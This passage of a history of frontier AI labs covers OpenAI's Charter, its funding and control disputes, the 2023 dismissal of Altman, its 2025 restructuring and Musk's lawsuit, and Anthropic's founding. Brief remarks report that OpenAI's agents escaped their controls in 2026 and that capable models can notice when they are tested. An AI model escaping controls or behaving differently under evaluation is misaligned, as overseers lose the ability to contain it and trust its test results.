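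The third safeguard was the Charter OpenAI published in April 2018. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

Suppose two laboratories are each a year from AGI, and each would like to spend six extra months on safety tests. Neither will risk the delay, because the other could use those months to finish first. If one stops competing and lends its staff to the other, the remaining laboratory can spend the six months on tests. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause in much this way, as a means of helping others with safety instead of racing them in the final stage of development.

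The promise would have been hard to enforce. OpenAI itself would judge whether a competitor was value-aligned, and its founders had started the company because they distrusted the leading one. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The Charter also required OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This was consistent with the promise, because a laboratory far behind the leader has nothing to give up by dropping out. But staying at the cutting edge was daily work for everyone at OpenAI, while the company might have to step aside only once, years later. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that the promise was missing from a new statement of OpenAI's principles, although the Charter was still on the company's website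 in June.

### A monopoly or a race

Hassabis had hoped that a single project would be free to slow down, but founding a second laboratory took that freedom away. Another reader of the emails wrote that Musk had ended up "dramatically heating up the race for AGI", in which DeepMind had previously had no real competition. A third thought the founders should have followed a simpler rule of accepting that AI will come but not hastening it themselves.

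The founders replied that a Google monopoly on AI was the greater danger, even if the AI itself was perfectly safe. In April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because it was wise to approach AI with caution and keep its power out of the hands of "any one company or person". Altman was still making this argument in a 2026 blog post quoted by Euronews, where he compared AGI to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels and wrote that the answer was "for no one to have the ring".

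Hassabis's failure to get DeepMind out of Google's control partly supports the founders. One reader of the emails thought that a clear lead for Hassabis, with his humanist values, should have been close to the best outcome for everyone else. A less trusting reader pointed out that he is a champion at Diplomacy, a board game that people win by betraying their allies. His character matters less than either reader assumed, because Google's managers would have made the final decisions.

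A single project was also unlikely to remain the only one for long. In 2012, according to Metz and colleagues, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind all bid for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. The big companies wanted better products more than AGI, but they were already paying very large sums for the few people who could build either.

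The founders' reply also has a weakness. Their fear of a monopoly depended on a small lead growing, in which case a second laboratory would compete for the same monopoly rather than spread power. Brockman hoped that many AI systems would keep one another in check, but that could happen only if leads stayed small, which would make Google's head start much less frightening. Altman's first email avoids the problem because he asked only that someone other than Google develop advanced AI first. That argument works even if the winner takes everything, provided that OpenAI would be a better winner than Google.

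### Money and computers

The launch announcement named donors who had together committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce the larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, in total around an eighth of the pledge. The Los Angeles Times gives Musk's share as $38 million. OpenAI had said at the start that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years, so the shortfall did not matter until its costs rose.

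On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a "massive" counter-offer. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore rival offers. Facebook had offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. In a February 2016 email published by Tech Emails, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years.

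Computers turned out to cost OpenAI more than people. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of computers mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, after OpenAI began to train a program to play the video game *Dota 2*. He explained why in an update included in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, by OpenAI (2024). A big cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments side by side but could not make one large experiment run quickly, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to make hundreds of processors work on a single experiment, and a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware to compete. A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than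 $10 billion of hardware.

If Sutskever was right, donations could not keep OpenAI at the cutting edge. It could find investors or accept a smaller role, perhaps in safety research, but the founders do not seem to have considered the smaller role for long.

### The dispute over control

In July 2017 Brockman gave Musk a rough plan for OpenAI. It would remain a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of *Dota*. Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step. The founders then spent six weeks arguing about who would control the new company.

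Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. He proposed to appoint four directors to a board of seven, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever holding the other three seats. This would give him "initial control", but he expected the board to grow quickly to about sixteen members, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes. Under his rules, however, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his four appointees could have blocked new directors and preserved his majority.

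On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent the others an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They argued that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which all of them feared from Hassabis, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk had argued that they could always protect themselves by leaving. They answered that once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual who left.

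In the email, the two men were nearly as critical of Altman and themselves. They asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motive. They admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they were thinking about how much their own shares would be worth in two or three years. Within two years of OpenAI's launch, its founders had begun to distrust one another with AGI for much the same reasons they distrusted Google.

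Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to the non-profit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Altman answered the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. In the court filing quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk says he had insisted that any new company support the non-profit's mission. His claim is compatible with OpenAI's version, since he could have wanted both to keep the mission and to run the company.

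According to notes by Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, at least one donor, Holden Karnofsky, disliked the idea of a for-profit and may have offered much more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman guessed the amount at $100 million. Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI a grant earlier that year, but he had made no firm commitment to give more, and even $100 million would have been much less than Sutskever thought AGI would cost.

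In January 2018 the founders considered selling digital tokens to raise money. Some of OpenAI's safety staff worried about the side effects, and Musk rejected the idea. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, then told Musk that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. He also thought publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. If he was right, OpenAI's openness was strengthening the monopoly it was meant to prevent. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could fund it by selling self-driving cars.

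Musk called him "exactly right". The others would not join Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of dollars a year. OpenAI did need that much money, but Musk was wrong to think it could not raise it.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

Donations were still coming in slowly. Altman testified that OpenAI had aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and give shares to employees but would limit the returns to both (OpenAI, 2019). The non-profit would control the company and own any returns above the limit.

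For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in. Take someone who invested $10 million and could therefore receive at most $1 billion:

- If the stake earned $300 million, the investor would keep all of it and the non-profit would get nothing.
- If it earned $1 billion, the investor would again keep everything.
- If it earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $4 billion.

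The cap was partly a way to share the wealth from AGI and partly a safety measure. An investor who has reached the limit gains nothing from further profit, so has no reason to press for a dangerous but lucrative release. Until then, the investor has the same reasons to press for one as any other shareholder. Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would hardly affect anyone's behaviour unless OpenAI became one of the most successful companies in history. A year earlier, according to Zilis's notes, Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 times with large companies.

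Under OpenAI's new board rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. This resembled the power that DeepMind's founders had obtained over any future AGI. It gave the directors great formal power, but using it would wipe out the stakes of the investors they needed to fund more computers.

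Microsoft had sought closer ties with OpenAI before. In 2016 it offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on the condition, among others, that OpenAI promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk said the offer made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped that condition. Although OpenAI was founded to compete with Google, it had been using Google's computers, and by the end of 2018 Altman was working on a deal to move its computing to Microsoft.

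After Musk left, Altman ran into Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a conference in Sun Valley, according to Metz and colleagues. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, about seven times what OpenAI says its donors had given in total. Dario Amodei, who led the work on OpenAI's language models, thought the deal was making the company too commercial, and he and several colleagues left in 2020.

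### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to publish less, as Sutskever had said it should. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing in a plausible style. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it first released only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Even if they were right, a laboratory that expected to build more dangerous models had good reason to practise holding them back.

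In 2020, OpenAI kept its GPT-3 model on its own computers and sold access to it. Customers sent in text over the internet and received the model's continuation. OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the service, which it could not have done if it had published the model. Keeping the model private served both safety and profit, so it is unclear from the decision which mattered more to OpenAI.

The sale of access departed from what OpenAI had said a year earlier. In its 2019 announcement, the company said it hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". A draft that Altman had sent Musk five days before also said the company was open to licensing income in the meantime, but the published version left this out. When Musk learned in October 2022 that investors might value OpenAI at $20 billion, he called it a "bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad but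 said he had seen no other way to raise the capital.

By then OpenAI had a much stronger model. In August 2022 Altman and Brockman showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates, who had doubted that language models could pass a test of critical thinking such as an advanced school biology exam. GPT-4 got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for several more months, but on 30 November it released a weaker model as a free web chatbot called ChatGPT.

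None of the founders' safeguards covered a release like ChatGPT. It did not threaten humanity, so the sort of board veto Altman had proposed in 2015 would not have applied. It was not AGI, so the Charter's promise to step aside did not apply either, and no investor was close to the hundredfold cap on returns. Yet ChatGPT did more to speed up OpenAI's competitors than anything the company had published. Google had not opened its own chatbot, LaMDA, to the general public, but now it rushed out a public one, Bard. Google's shares were down 11 per cent three months after ChatGPT appeared. In his first weeks at OpenAI, Brockman had hoped it would enter the field as a "neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning, instead of any one company. Metz and colleagues write that most people now thought Google had lost the race to OpenAI.

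## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, and the company changes its legal form, 2023 to 2026

A year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman, but he was chief executive again within five days. Their defeat is the best evidence so far on whether a governance commitment can hold a frontier laboratory to its purpose, because they had the legal power to enforce one and used it. DeepMind's founders never got real power over Google, so their safeguards were never tested.

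### The board and its duties

The non-profit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company that employed the staff and took investors' money, so the non-profit's board had final authority over both. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who owned no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

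Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out its directors, but OpenAI's investors could not. OpenAI's directors owed their legal duties to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, so they could lawfully make a decision that cost investors all their money. OpenAI is registered in Delaware, where the attorney general acts for the people a charity exists to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

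The board had shrunk from nine members to six that year because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, had left and nobody had replaced them. Four votes were now enough for a majority, which would have taken five on a board of nine.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

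Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power. On the first day, Microsoft told reporters that it remained committed to Murati and her team, according to O'Brien (2023). But Murati was soon trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence that Altman had done something wrong, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a review of the episode by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

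Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the directors a letter demanding that they reinstate the two men and resign. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise join Microsoft too, which had assured them it had jobs for all of OpenAI's employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

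On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman came back without board seats and the new directors ordered an outside inquiry into what had happened.

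### Candour, safety or control

Because the directors had explained so little, outsiders guessed at their reasons. Many speculated that the board had seen something frightening in the laboratory. Others thought it wanted to slow down a company that was releasing products too fast, or that Altman and the board were fighting over control.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the inquiry, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had given their real reason in public and had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

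There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the inquiry, had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). The summary does not settle whether the accusation against Altman was fair, since the firm confirmed only that the directors believed it. The finding that nothing obliged them to remove him also does less to clear him than it seems to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and hardly any conduct would legally force it to.

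Two of the directors have since given details. Toner told the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also accused him of lying to other directors to try to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Taylor replied by citing WilmerHale's findings.

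In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year.

Toner and Sutskever were both parties to the quarrel, so their accounts do not settle why the board dismissed Altman. Within days of the dismissal, Sutskever wanted Altman back, while Toner said in November 2026 that she would of course vote the same way again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Since they still describe the same complaint despite this disagreement, concern about Altman's candour was very probably the immediate cause.

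Safety was still relevant, because the directors' job was to judge whether the company was handling a dangerous technology well, and they depended on Altman for much of what they knew. If they could not believe him, they could not do that job, even if no particular model worried them. They also needed the power to dismiss him, which they would have lost if he had replaced Toner with an ally, because the board would then have split three to three.

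The best evidence that some directors were also thinking about safety is Sutskever's testimony that, the following weekend, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. This would have come close to fulfilling the Charter's promise to step aside for a more careful project. Sutskever was unhappy about the idea, and the merger did not happen.

### Why the board lost

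The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not stop employees from leaving. Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk in 2017 that a company on track to AGI would matter far more than anyone who left it, but they were thinking of people leaving one at a time. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together, and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

Many employees also owned shares in the company below the non-profit. They were about to sell some of them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman explains their support differently. In November 2026 he attributed it to having brought together people motivated by the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). The letter cannot show which explanation is right. The directors had given employees no reason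 to take their side, so people who cared only about the mission or only about the money could have signed it.

Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so with the staff as well it could have carried on the work with little interruption. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of the directors' duties, because a charity for safe AGI may close a laboratory that it thinks is unsafe. But after Microsoft's offer, if the directors had closed OpenAI, the same people would have built the same models inside an ordinary company with no non-profit above it, so even a director who cared only about safety had a good reason to give in.

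The directors also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Even Shear, whom they had chosen, had to demand their evidence. If they had published Sutskever's memo on the Friday, the staff might have been divided. Better preparation could have won the directors time and allies, though they would still have needed Microsoft's computers and investors' money.

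When Altman returned to the board in March 2024, OpenAI added three directors with long experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline might have helped the old board, which had relied on a few executives for information that Altman did not give it.

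### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

The last few words limited the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose it had 100 units then and owed the team 20. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, it could keep the promise by spending only 2 per cent on the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, because the company had made it in an announcement, not a contract.

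The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sutskever was more polite, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. The Decoder lists both men among several leading researchers who left in the months after Altman's return.

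OpenAI continued to do safety research after the team ended. The team had needed a large share of a scarce resource, but Sutskever, its most senior defender, could no longer defend it effectively after voting in November to dismiss the chief executive. Similar disputes have continued. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three dismissed employees allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

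### The new legal form

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review that October. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions". By then, after pressure from both attorneys general, the company had already agreed that the non-profit would remain in control.

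On 28 October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

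The new form abolished the limit on investors' returns. The early investor whose $10 million earned $5 billion would once have left $4 billion to the non-profit, but now keeps everything. In exchange, the Foundation has a 26 per cent share from the first dollar of profit. This leaves it better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but probably worse off if OpenAI makes the enormous profits for which the founders designed the cap, although the warrant would make up some of the difference.

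Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made this complaint in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He argued that the non-profit had held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion, and compared the deal to talking a mugger down to half your money. The objection is serious for people who expect AGI soon, because the profits above the cap would have been largest with AGI. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) answered that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for work on diseases and on protecting society from AI's risks, which a claim on distant profits could not have paid for.

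Both attorneys general attached conditions. The most important ones in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell itself or create new shares with a vote on directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
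- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and only observes the company's. A second director must give up any seat on the company's board within a year.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change of mission or a weakening of its own special shares.

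The rule on safety goes further than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, under which directors balance a public purpose against profit. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a safety question. A decision to release a model in March instead of June involves both safety and revenue, and the company's managers will usually be the first to decide whether it counts as a safety question.

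### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to the non-profit, remove both men and end the for-profit company, according to Ruwitch (2026).

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The cut-off dates for his claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 (International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). By August 2021, OpenAI had created its capped-profit company, taken $1 billion from Microsoft and begun to sell access to GPT-3.

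The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Under the verdict form, they had to skip that question once they had found that a claim had been filed too late, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk therefore has some reason to call his defeat a technicality. The time limit is a particular obstacle in a case like this one, because OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years. A donor has little harm to point to after the first step, but may be too late to sue once the direction is obvious. But OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023 and would have gained if a court had dismantled OpenAI.

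Musk promised to appeal. By mid-October 2026 he had not yet filed, because other claims were still open and the judge had not granted his request for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. The remaining dispute is mostly about competition law. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them. The judge has expressed doubts about this, given the "fierce competition" in AI. The judge has also appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire case.

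The attorneys general achieved more than Musk did, keeping the non-profit in control without a trial. Unlike him, they had no competing business. State law gave them a role in protecting charities, and OpenAI wanted their agreement before it changed its legal form.

### What the Foundation can still do

Taylor calls the new structure the strongest "mission-focused governance" in the industry. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) also welcomed a deal that leaves a non-profit in charge. The best argument for this view is the committee's power over releases. In 2023 the directors had one drastic measure, dismissing Altman, and they had to justify it by accusing a popular man of dishonesty. Delaying a model is a much smaller step. The committee does not have to show that anybody has behaved badly, and employees are unlikely to resign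 en masse over a few more months of tests.

Paul Christiano, a well-known critic of the industry, joined the committee and the Foundation's board in September 2026. While working at OpenAI, he had helped invent a standard way of training chatbots from people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre to study whether AI models might threaten their makers. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that Christiano sees a considerable risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the near future, and does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could make the risk much smaller if it acts well.

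Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The non-profit did try once, when it dismissed Altman, but it had to back down within days, which supports Weissman's view more than it weakens it. He can also point out that when the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company they were supposed to supervise. OpenAI says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Those directors must take yearly training on their duty to the mission, which the company's own compliance officer helps to provide. The Foundation's board may also give up its special shares, and with them its control. California's attorney general would get notice of that, but the memorandum does not give him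 a veto.

The conditions also don't fix the weaknesses that decided the outcome in 2023. OpenAI's employees can still leave. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's supplier of computing, but it has rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030, or until AGI arrives if that is sooner, and OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents escaped their controls. This shows that the company can stop when its own managers are alarmed, but stopping would be harder if a committee had to overrule them.

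OpenAI also needs investors far more than it did in 2023. It had about 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized sales at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months, and its quarterly performance at nearly 20 per cent below the company's own projections. In the third quarter OpenAI spent more than twice what it earned, with revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, not counting the shares it gave to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

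The company has postponed its stock market listing, perhaps until 2027, and in July it appointed two bank chiefs to its boards, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Meanwhile, it sells shares privately. On 6 November it received $11 billion from investors who valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The $11 billion would cover roughly one more quarter like the last. If Kolter's committee held back a major model for much longer than that, OpenAI would have to ask investors for more money with less to show them.

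## Anthropic: a second departure and its growth into a leading company

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders. They then argued against OpenAI, as its founders had argued against Google, that more careful people should be at the front of the field. Anthropic put more of its promises in writing than DeepMind or OpenAI had, and it kept some of them even when doing so hurt the company. It also grew faster than either. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion, compared with about $10 billion at OpenAI, and in November it sold shares to the public in the largest stock market listing on record.

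### The departure from OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and had co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Anthropic's seven co-founders as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

Amodei's explanation for leaving has shifted a little over the years. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In a podcast covered by NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he talked about differences of vision and his belief in scaling, the idea that models keep improving as they get bigger and train on more data. That belief alone cannot explain why he left, since OpenAI was scaling language models faster than any other company. By June 2026 he was blunter,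 asking why anyone would argue with a person whose vision they did not share and whom they did not trust, according to Business Today (2026).

Reporters who spoke to other people at OpenAI tell a more personal story. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes Amodei's objection to the Microsoft deal, but also a complaint about how Altman made decisions. Amodei's group believed, she writes, that Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting people who disagreed think they still had a say. More than one of the group complained about this to individual board members. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, based on interviews with current and former staff of both companies, traces the tension to 2016 and a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco where the Amodei siblings lived.

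OpenAI's board dismissed Altman three years later over a very similar complaint. This makes the earlier complaint more believable, though some directors may have formed their opinion partly from what Amodei's group had told them.

Hao also thinks the split was about power, and that Amodei wanted to direct the development of AI according to his own values. Someone who believes that the first builder's character matters enormously, and who distrusts the present builder, will want control for that reason alone. The group could have started a research institute instead of another frontier laboratory, but one of those who left told Hao that the cost of training a leading model was rising so quickly that they were "on a clock" if they wanted to compete. So they planned to build frontier models from the start, and did not drift into it later for money.

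### Who paid for it

The AI safety movement provided much of Anthropic's early funding. Jaan Tallinn, who had already invested in DeepMind, led a $124 million round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whom Altman had once proposed as an overseer of OpenAI, also invested. Moskovitz's fortune also funded Open Philanthropy, the foundation run by Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the movement's biggest donors. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024.

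These investors had unusual reasons to tolerate slow progress towards a product, but Anthropic soon needed more money than they could provide. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told investors it would need to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a single model. Google and Amazon both invested that year, and Amazon had put in $8 billion by the end of 2024. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, up to $10 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that Anthropic would in turn buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

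DeepMind had one owner, and OpenAI depended for years on one supplier. Anthropic learned from this and took money from several companies that compete with one another, none of which could control it as Google controlled DeepMind. Under the share structure that Anthropic adopted for its listing, strategic partners have hardly any voting rights, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They still have influence, because Anthropic cannot train or run its models without their chips and data centres.

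### The race to the top

Anthropic's reason for building the models it fears runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can find out how advanced AI goes wrong, and test remedies, only by working on the most capable models.
2. A company at the frontier can set a standard of care that its competitors feel pressure to match. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".
3. Both of these cost a great deal, and selling the models pays for them.

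Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* combines all three in one sentence and concludes that safety and commercial success usually help each other.

The first step is partly true. Some dangers, such as a model noticing when people are testing it, appear only in capable models, so nobody could have studied them properly on the small models of 2018. But this doesn't mean the researchers must own the model. OpenAI or Google could let outsiders study theirs, and much of the research on how models work internally uses small models. Anthropic would answer that outsiders get only the access a company chooses to give them and cannot change how it trains the next model.

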